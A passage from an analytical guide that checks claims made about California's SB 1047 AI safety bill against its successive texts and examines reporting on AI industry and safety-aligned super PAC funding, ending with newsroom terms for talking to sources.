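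Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and let employees take concerns to the state.

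California's attorney general would enforce these duties in civil court. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry before the veto. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

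By then the legislature had rewritten most of the passages that opponents attacked. The table follows five of them.

| | Before 5 June 2024 | From 5 June | July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer had to show about danger | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same, plus fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | The same, but only fine-tuning that costs over $10 million |
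| Copies to be shut down | Those held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or a computing cluster's operator | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| False certification to the state | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | No mention of perjury |
| Civil penalty without harm or imminent threat | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not for breaches of the developer's safety duties |

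### Three articles on the opposition

On 10 July 2024, Transformer (2024) reported in "Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill" that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator had joined several trade groups in trying to stop SB 1047. Large companies also objected in writing. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation in California.

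In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation on 15 August 2024, Lovely contrasted the labs' warnings about dangerous AI with their reluctance to accept this bill. None of the major AI companies supported it at the time. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law, and a researcher at another company wrote that safety colleagues there seemed broadly in favor. Anthropic had offered support if the legislature made extensive changes. The companies later divided, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, listed OpenAI, Meta and Google as opponents and xAI and, eventually, Anthropic as supporters.

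Lovely was hardest on a16z, writing that its founders and partners had "brazenly lied" about the bill. After the August amendments, Hashim and Lovely's *Lies and deception* (2024) repeated the charge at greater length, accusing the firm of "misleading claims and outright lies". The two writers also traced how the claims spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated one of them in Fortune without disclosing that a16z had invested in her company. Representative Nancy Pelosi then cited Li, along with a letter from other members of Congress, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the letter.

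The firm did not respond to Hashim and Lovely's request for comment, but it had already defended its statements to Wiener. He had complained about them on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator* (2024), and on 2 August a16z (2024) replied with a 14-page letter in which its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, cited the bill section by section. *Lies and deception* doesn't mention that letter, which is the best available statement of the firm's case.

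### Proof of safety

On 19 June 2024 a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. Midha said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes listed in the bill, and called this an impossible standard.

The version in print that day, dated 5 June, let a developer claim an exemption from most duties by giving "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The California Legislature had just added a sentence saying that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer who couldn't give that assurance could still train the model, subject to the bill's safety duties, including a protocol giving reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability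 or that safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk. So a company could lawfully build a model with a hazardous capability if it controlled the danger well enough.

Midha's claim was false about both the standard and the consequences of missing it. The older text of the bill seems a weak excuse. The interview was edited from a podcast episode, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), which came out on 6 June, only a day after the amendment. But in the interview Midha and Harris discuss the new $100 million threshold, which came in the same set of amendments, so they knew that the text was changing.

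Wiener's July letter did not directly address the claim that the bill demanded proof, and Ramaswamy did not repeat it. He quoted the sentence about certainty and complained that the bill never explained what "reasonable assurance" did mean, which is a fair objection to vague drafting.

"Misleading" is too mild a word for Midha's claim. Whether it was a lie in June depends on whether Midha had read one new line in a long bill, and nobody has shown that Midha had. But a16z's own lawyer had quoted the line by 2 August, so any later statement from the firm that developers must prove their models safe would be a lie. Lovely's article in The Nation quotes such a statement, about having to certify that models "cannot be used to cause harm", but gives no date for it.

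Hashim and Lovely made a smaller mistake of the same kind when they wrote that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". Until 5 June, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* also describes the change. The older phrase didn't require certainty either, because it included "reasonably", but it sounds much closer to what Midha said.

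### Shutting down open models

Companies such as Meta release open models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Developers can switch off models on their own servers but not copies on other people's computers. If SB 1047 had required them to switch off those copies, it would have ended the open release of covered models. Li wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", and *Lies and deception* lists the claim as one of a16z's two main falsehoods.

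Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy replied that the bill was not written that way. By July, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model", or stopping "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The phrase about control appeared only in the item on derivatives, so on Ramaswamy's reading, a developer had to be able to stop the covered model itself wherever it was running.

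Ramaswamy read that clause accurately but missed the effect of another definition. The committee's June draft counted even "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. A downloaded copy of an open model was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the developer did not have to be able to stop it. The committee had amended the definition for this purpose and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

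Still, nobody should need two definitions and an inference to learn whether an open release is legal. The legislature evidently saw the problem, because the final text refers to "a covered model controlled by a developer". The version before 5 June was worse, because it covered copies in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. That earlier wording is a problem for *Lies and deception*, which quotes Wiener as saying that "the bill has never required" developers to retain control over derivatives that had left their hands. Wiener's sentence began "we believe the bill has never required", and dropping the first two words turned his opinion of an unclear text into a statement of fact. Lovely's article in The Nation also relied on Wiener's account of his intentions on this point instead of quoting the clause.

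The a16z reading of the shutdown clause was arguable, and "lie" is the wrong word for it. The prediction that the clause would devastate open-source AI was much weaker. Opponents would have had a stronger argument against the duties on derivatives. Developers would have had to guard against critical harms from altered versions of their models, up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested training on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million in the original training. A company that released an open model would have been answerable for safeguards that strangers could remove with very little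 fine-tuning.

### Criminal liability

In the June interview, the interviewer said that developers would face civil and, "in some cases", criminal liability under SB 1047. Midha added that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology. In a letter organized by Y Combinator, founders went further, writing that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

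The June and July versions of the bill did include a criminal penalty. They required a senior officer of the developer to certify compliance every year "under penalty of perjury", and to describe the model's dangers and the chance that its safeguards would fail. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

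Ramaswamy largely accepted this account of perjury. He argued that the officer would be swearing to judgments about uncertain risks, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated, since a prosecutor would have to show that the officer did not believe the assessment. The objection about padded certificates is more persuasive, and it holds even if no officer is ever convicted.

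Y Combinator's claim was false, but the interviewer's sentence was literally true, and *Lies and deception* is unfair to it. Hashim and Lovely wrote that the firm had mentioned criminal liability without noting that it applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. But the introduction to the interview explains that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury. Midha's answer misled readers by describing criminal liability as something developers would face "when downstream users do something bad". The bill did not make developers criminally liable for what their users did, so "misleading" is the right word for the interview as a whole. The final text dropped the perjury clause and required only a signed statement of compliance.

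### The burden on startups

Wiener wrote that SB 1047 covered "only large labs, not startups", because of the $100 million threshold. Midha had argued in June that small companies would soon meet the threshold too. According to Midha, as algorithms improved, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would match the abilities of the largest models of the time, and the bill would "quickly expand" to cover them.

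Whether Midha's argument is correct depends on the version of the bill. Before 5 June, the bill also covered any model that performed about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, so the argument would have held. The June amendments deleted that clause, so when the interview appeared, the bill no longer covered a model that reached the same ability with less computing power. Cheaper computing narrowed the bill's coverage, because the bill excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, however capable it was.

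Ramaswamy had a better argument in August. The amended bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and it set no minimum cost for this. That much fine-tuning would have been expensive at first, about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. But the price would fall, and the bill contained nothing to exclude cheap fine-tuning later. Lovely didn't account for fine-tuning when he wrote in The Nation that SB 1047 "applies only to models that cost at least $100 million to train". The legislature added the $10 million minimum that month.

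The letter's other arguments about startups are poor. Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill's duties fell mainly on developers, and the committee's draft defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power. A startup that made small changes to someone else's model was not a developer. He also wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but he compared it with the computing power used to train models such as Llama 3.1 from scratch. Exceeding it in training did not make any of the three a covered model.

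He also noted that several startups in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million. This is a reasonable reply to the assumption that startups are always small, although a startup that raises that much won't necessarily spend it on one model. The general claim that SB 1047 would burden startups was misleading, but it included an arguable complaint about fine-tuning.

### The claims of the bill's supporters

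Wiener's July letter contains a false statement of its own. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text did require harm or an imminent threat for some remedies, such as an order to delete a model, but not for the civil penalty. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the model's cost for a first violation even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic was asking the legislature to end this "broad pre-harm enforcement", and Lovely reported in August that Wiener was reluctant to give it up entirely, which implies that the bill contained it.

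Wiener also wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Lovely repeated this in The Nation as a reason companies would not leave the state. Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill required no connection with California, which is true of the June and September texts. A court might have read such a requirement into the law.

Members of Congress told Newsom in August that SB 1047 would force companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. *Lies and deception* counts this claim among the opponents' lies. It quotes Sunny Gandhi, a cosponsor of the bill, who called the claim "incorrect on two counts" because the guidance existed and the bill did not require companies to follow it. The 5 June version had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's, but later amendments removed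 that duty, so by August the members of Congress were wrong about the requirement. They were partly right about the guidance, because NIST had issued only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August.

By the same standard, Hashim and Lovely would have had to call Wiener a liar too. It seems more likely that he was describing a complicated bill carelessly, or as he meant it to work. The same could be true of some of the bill's opponents. *Lies and deception* makes less allowance for this. For example, it describes Martin Casado, an a16z partner, as "confessing the lie" when he retracted a claim that researchers had solved the "black box" problem of AI, but people also retract statements that they believed when they made them.

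### What good-faith critics argued

In one sentence, Hashim and Lovely conceded that there was a reasonable case against SB 1047 and named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who both write newsletters on AI, as critics who had argued in good faith. They did not explain either writer's argument. Ball's main objection was that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. A general-purpose model has both harmless and dangerous uses, and its developer can't foresee them all.

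Ramaswamy made a related point when he noted that building biological weapons and attacking computer systems were already crimes. The usual reply is that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late, and that only the developer can test a model before its release. This disagreement is partly about how likely such catastrophes are, so checking claims against a bill's text cannot settle it.

Other criticisms were about drafting, and several led to changes in the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could only find out by training and testing it. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. Anthropic argued that the state should let developers design their own safety plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The final text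 moved in this direction by tying most civil penalties to harm or an imminent threat. Some opponents acknowledged the changes but remained opposed. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener and the Assembly with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems in the bill's structure.

*Lies and deception* showed that several popular claims about SB 1047 were false, which was useful while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, but it said little about the objections that had improved it. In response to a16z's complaint that the bill lacked expert input, the article named the researcher Dan Hendrycks without mentioning that he ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill. A later section considers whether the writers' ties shaped such choices.

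### Later bills

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and avoided most of the disputed wording. The 2024 claims about SB 1047 would have almost no basis in its text. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to give assurance that a model is safe. Its penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue threshold addresses the argument about startups far better than one based on a model's cost, since a new company may spend heavily on training long before it earns much.

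The proposed federal ban on state AI laws was harder to check because its wording changed quickly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws, as part of a large budget bill. When Obsolete reported on the proposal in June, senators were working on a different version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. "The bill bans state AI laws" was a fair summary of the House text but only an arguable one of the Senate's, because a state could keep its laws if it gave up the money. Senators also disagreed about whether the condition applied to $500 million of new funds or to the entire broadband program of about $42 billion. At the end of June two senators agreed on a five-year version, but the deal collapsed within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

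New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in June 2025. Governors there often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and they negotiate the amendments in private. Transformer revealed in a December 2025 exclusive that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace much of the act with language from SB 53. Anyone checking claims about the act against the legislature's website would have been reading a version she did not intend to keep.

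Hochul signed the act later that month, after reaching a deal with the legislature. The agreed version followed SB 53 in many respects but was stricter in some. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The deal cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Transformer had therefore reported Hochul's opening position, which was close to the final version but not identical to it.

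Claims about a bill that hasn't been introduced are even harder to check. When a bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, reporters had no official series of dated versions to consult like the one for SB 1047. Before comparing claims with such a draft, a reporter has to establish who wrote it and whether it is the latest version.

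## Tracing the money behind AI lobbying and elections

Companies that want to influence a bill or an election often pay other groups to campaign for them, and the groups' names seldom show who is funding them. US law requires many of these groups to disclose some information about their finances. The records are free to read online, so small newsrooms have the same access to them as large ones.

| Record | What it shows | How late it appears | What it hides |
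|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying reports | Who hired which lobbyists, on which issues, for roughly how much | 20 days after each quarter | Which officials the lobbyists met, and most spending on public campaigns |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | A super PAC's donors, transfers and cash, and its spending for or against candidates | A day or two for most campaign spending, up to several months for donors | People who give through a nonprofit, and whom a hired firm pays in turn |
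| Nonprofit tax returns | Income, spending, officers, grants and the best-paid contractors | Usually 5 to 11 months after the financial year, sometimes much longer | Donors' names |
| Google's and Meta's advertising libraries | The ads, who placed them, and a range for cost and views | Within days | Who funds the advertiser, and paid posts by influencers |

Donors can use delays in disclosure to keep their donations secret. Leading the Future (2026), a super PAC that AI industry investors set up, filed its first FEC report on 30 January 2026, covering the period from 15 August 2025. A donation from its first week could stay secret for more than five months.

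Payments are also hard to follow once they leave a super PAC. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, but the network denies it.

Ad libraries show what a group tells different voters, which financial filings can't. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used Google's library to study more than 300 video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, Leading the Future's other affiliate supported a Republican whom an ad called a "MAGA warrior".

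### Facebook ads against AI regulation

The American Edge Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against regulating technology companies, spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on Facebook ads from February to June 2024. Hashim added up the figures from Meta's ad library for Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, published that July. The group ran more than 150 ads warning that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. In many of them, it asked people to write to their representatives to oppose "anti-innovation legislation", without making clear which legislation it meant.

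Tax records and CNBC reporting showed that Meta had given the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 financial years. The latest return available to Hashim, for 2021–22, showed another $47.5 million from one or more unnamed donors. "Meta-funded" is therefore accurate for the group's early years. No record Hashim cited shows that Meta also paid for the AI ads, though that is a reasonable guess.

"Floods" is too strong, since the ads cost less than $40,000 a month and the group had recently taken in $47.5 million in a year. The article also says at least six million people viewed the ads, but Meta's library counts views, and one person can account for many of them.

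Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, replied with a statement about the Chinese threat to America's technological lead. Meta did not respond. The article's harshest description of the group, as Facebook's "anti-regulatory attack dog", came from the Tech Transparency Project, a campaigning watchdog that had already tracked the group's spending on antitrust in *Working the Refs*.

### How much Leading the Future had

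Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with the backing of Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several other investors. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* explained the plan, drawing mostly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker. The model was Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies rewarded friendly politicians in 2024 and attacked hostile ones, often in ads that never mentioned crypto. The new network's two leaders were Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, cofounder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory.

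Transformer wrote that the network was launching with "more than $100m in funding", but the filings show much less. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows a total of $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, nearly all of it from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In October 2026, Transformer still reported that the super PAC had launched with more than $100 million.

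The network claimed in April to have raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $64 million more than its main super PAC had reported. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may have gone to the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign without naming its donors. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash by late August.

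Innovation Council Action, a group close to the Trump administration, had promised to spend $100 million. In *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, Transformer reported that it had searched federal and state records and found no spending by the group. It also found that an officer had filed to dissolve the group and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. Transformer qualified its finding of no spending with "as far as we can tell", which was necessary because a nonprofit's spending on anything other than elections may not appear until its tax return.

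### From a tax return to a conclusion

Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI. He also runs the Digital First Project, which describes itself as a nonprofit working for better internet access and "market-friendly policies". In January 2026, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* argued that Digital First was really a way of funding Targeted Victory, where Leamer had been a vice president. Hashim's reasoning went as follows:

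1. Digital First does not exist as a legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up in 2022.
2. American Resolve's tax returns show that it spent $266,405 in 2022, of which $200,405 went to Targeted Victory. In 2023 it spent $399,473, of which the firm received $344,038. It had no payroll in 2022.
3. Stephen DeMaura, who set up American Resolve, was a vice president of Targeted Victory at the time, and a partner in the firm runs it now.
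4. **Inference:** American Resolve "appears to be a channel" for funding Targeted Victory.

The returns show that Targeted Victory received 75 percent of American Resolve's spending in the first year and 86 percent in the second, but they don't show why. The 2022 payment was for "media consulting placement", which probably included the price of advertising space. If so, the firm would have passed much of the money on to broadcasters and websites. A nonprofit without staff also has to hire somebody, and its founders may have chosen the firm they knew. Invoices would show how much Targeted Victory kept, but they aren't public.

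Hashim uses "appears" to mark the conclusion as an inference, but the headline is worded less carefully. It says that American Resolve is "sending most of its money" to the firm, although the 2024 return doesn't show where that year's $157,500 went. Targeted Victory had received only 52 percent of American Resolve's 2022 and 2023 income by the end of 2023, because much of the rest was still unspent. The headline also says that the consultancy created the nonprofit, but the article shows only that one of the consultancy's vice presidents did.

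The article also reports that Meta hired Targeted Victory in 2022 to turn the public against TikTok, and that Digital First ran ads against TikTok in early 2023. Many readers will conclude that Meta paid for those ads. The article doesn't make that claim, and none of the records in it shows that Meta paid, though it may have.

Leamer replied but did not address the payments. He said Transformer and its staff had ties to organizations on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI", and he provided no list of donors. DeMaura, Targeted Victory and American Resolve's current head did not respond.

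The article built on Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* from the previous month, which had used company filings and a lobbying registration to find other people from the firm. Build American AI's legal president was a former managing director of the firm, and another former executive was now a registered lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz. These records show where people worked, but former employees don't necessarily act for their old employer.

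### Paying for supporters

In February 2026, Build American AI announced that more than 500,000 people, whom it called "grassroots advocates", had signed up to support it, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* then looked up the group's ads in Google's and Meta's ad libraries. By early March, $500,000 to $600,000 had been spent on ads that asked people for their contact details so that they could help American AI "beat China". These ads had been shown 10 to 12 million times.

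If every supporter signed up through the ads, each sign-up cost $1.00 to $1.20. Transformer wrote only that ads appeared to be the main source of sign-ups, since the ad libraries don't show who signs up. One sign-up for every 20 to 24 views would be a very good result for online advertising, so some supporters may have signed up another way. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions.

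Transformer acknowledged that many political groups use such tactics and that the list seemed to contain plenty of real people, but it couldn't determine how many of them cared about the cause. Some may have misunderstood it, because one ad said "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation. Apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found regulation mentioned on the group's website only in a template letter asking lawmakers to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

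Transformer also reported that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, while NOTUS had put the gift at $5 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the super PACs had raised about $51 million by then and still had $49.6 million, so $5 million can't have left the network.

### The campaign finance tracker

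Transformer launched its AI Campaign Finance Tracker on 6 March 2026. The tracker collects new FEC filings every six hours, groups individual donors by employer and replaces old figures when a committee corrects them, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. It covers super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI regulation and labels them "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety".

Irwin immediately used the tracker to compare strategies in the first primaries. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate had spent $747,550 on Chris Gober in Texas, who won easily, while candidates backed by a rival network, Public First, were in close contests. Irwin concluded that Leading the Future was backing candidates who were sure to win, while Public First was trying to change results. The tracker's four entries for Gober add up to Irwin's figure. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*,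 found that Fairshake also backed likely winners. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) can show spending and fundraising totals that cover different periods. On 1 December, it showed that Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the Leading the Future network, had spent $2.51 million and raised nothing. Both figures were correct, but the spending figure was current and the fundraising total stopped at 30 September.

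Grouping donors by employer can also miss related gifts. Greg Brockman's $12.5 million gift is listed under OpenAI, but Anna Brockman's equal gift has no employer listed. The employer column in FEC filings can still be useful. Center for Political Accountability (2026) counted at least $428,000 in political gifts from one OpenAI researcher, who wanted to push back against Brockman and other donors.

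Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) links to the original filings, and some entries need checking against them. For 13 February, it lists two payments of $555,568 by Think Big in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. and two more of the same amount in support of Melissa Bean. These may be separate purchases, or Think Big may have reported the same purchase twice.

Totals also depend on the date and the choice of committees. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, cited the tracker's figure of $27.9 million for the industry's side, taken on 6 November. Transformer had reported a higher figure, $28.4 million, three weeks earlier, and the network had kept spending since then. Gage also objected to the tracker's two labels, because "pro-safety" covers both people who fear catastrophe and populists who mainly object to the companies' power.

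### OpenAI and its president's super PAC

The filings name the Brockmans as donors of $25 million to Leading the Future and don't name OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, posted on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

Later that month, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published text messages from Leamer. On 3 May he had written that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". A Leading the Future spokesman replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

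Leamer may have named the company when he meant its president. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, which gave to Build American AI, so the denials could be true and Leamer's account of his funding merely imprecise. His messages are good evidence of how a senior insider saw OpenAI's role, but weak evidence that the company itself paid. The same article reported that people in AI policy circles believed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had picked Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither organization denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence for what is otherwise a rumor.

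Lovely argued in Obsolete on 10 September that hardly anyone outside OpenAI believed its denials. Most of the evidence came from other outlets, such as Wired's report that Lehane had helped set up Leading the Future but said he was no longer involved in running it. The most useful part was a remark by Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. If so, the super PAC could affect OpenAI's reputation in Congress even if the company had no control over it.

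Lovely concluded that "OpenAI leadership wants to kill regulations using any means necessary", which the evidence doesn't support. Transformer had reported in June that OpenAI now backed a fairly strong Illinois safety bill and had suggested it, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as a model for federal law. Lovely didn't mention this, though a skeptic could call it tactical. The article also dated Leamer's messages to June instead of May. OpenAI did not respond to questions that Lovely had sent less than a day before publication.

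### A quarter without donations

The super PAC Leading the Future reported no new donations for July to September 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), published on 16 October, focused on this and described the super PAC as "in dire straits". The network had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost a New York congressional primary. It still had over $20 million. Semafor had also reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested.

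Leading the Future has so few donors that one quarter without donations would not prove much by itself. The tracker listed only five up to the end of March, and four of them had given at least $12.5 million each. But earlier filings suggest that it also raised little from April to June, unless it had large other expenses. It had $51.1 million at the end of March and gave $20 million to its affiliates over the next three months. It ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Large donations had probably stopped about six months before Transformer's story.

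Hashim thought Leading the Future had bet on the wrong side of public opinion, and expected no "big moves" before the election. That forecast was roughly right. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The network did spend at least $3.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The loss doesn't confirm Hashim's explanation, though, because Democrats did very well generally that year.

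### Money on the safety side

Transformer has published at least one harsh investigation of who funds safety-aligned super PACs. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it a "dark money" vehicle and calculated that it had put at least $5.5 million of secret money into elections through its super PACs. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on condition that none of it would influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from people whose names voters couldn't learn.

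This deduction is sound if Public First Action followed Anthropic's condition. If anything, the article overstated the condition's effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for polls and issue ads, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer also credited Leading the Future with naming all its donors, and reported a watchdog's concern that Bores's campaign may have illegally coordinated with a super PAC that supported him.

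Smaller examples include the story about Build American AI's mailing list, which mocked Public First Action for attacking "Big Tech" with money from a $380 billion company. In March, Irwin pointed out that two of Public First's candidates had almost no public record on AI, and relayed reports that undermined Bores's account of why he left the data company Palantir.

But Transformer seems to have published nothing on Public First like its work on Targeted Victory, which detailed the staff's former employers and the payments to contractors. At first the difference in scale could justify that. Leading the Future came first, announced more money, and had an affiliate that later admitted that one of its contractors was behind fake social media accounts. That justification weakened during 2026. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios'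 *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By Gage's count, safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million by early November, compared with the industry's $27.9 million. Transformer's October story presented the growth of this money as a setback for Leading the Future and didn't mention the anonymous donors.

Obsolete has examined Public First and its allies less. Lovely lists a dozen analysis pieces published since December 2024, and none of the headlines is about these groups. Lovely doesn't regularly cover campaign finance, but the one article on a super PAC was about the industry's super PAC.

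Other publications have treated the two sides more alike. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines Anthropic's gifts with those of OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders into a total of more than $180 million from a very small group with an interest in how AI is regulated. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, has its own database, and its *Public First* says the network "claims to be pushing for stronger AI regulation", wording as skeptical as anything Transformer has used about Build American AI.

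## Reporting on safety promises, departures and leaks at AI companies

Current and former employees tell reporters what an AI company's managers say to their staff and why its safety researchers leave, and sometimes pass on documents. Campaign filings and tax returns don't contain this information. Employees can lose their jobs for talking, so the reporter and the source usually agree beforehand on how the reporter may use the conversation.

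### Terms for talking to a reporter

Transformer publishes its terms for speaking with sources. Conversations are on the record unless both sides agree otherwise, so the reporter can quote the source by name. On background, the reporter can quote the source only under a description they have agreed on, such as "a former OpenAI employee". Off the record, the reporter can't quote the source and can use the information only if someone else supplies it. Both sides have to agree before the conversation. A source who says something and then asks to go off the record depends on the reporter's goodwill. Other newsrooms use these terms somewhat differently, particularly "background", so a cautious source asks what the reporter means by them.

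Transformer also promises never to describe a company's press officer as "a source familiar". Readers tend to trust an anonymous insider more than a spokesperson, and without this rule a company could pass off its official line as a leak.

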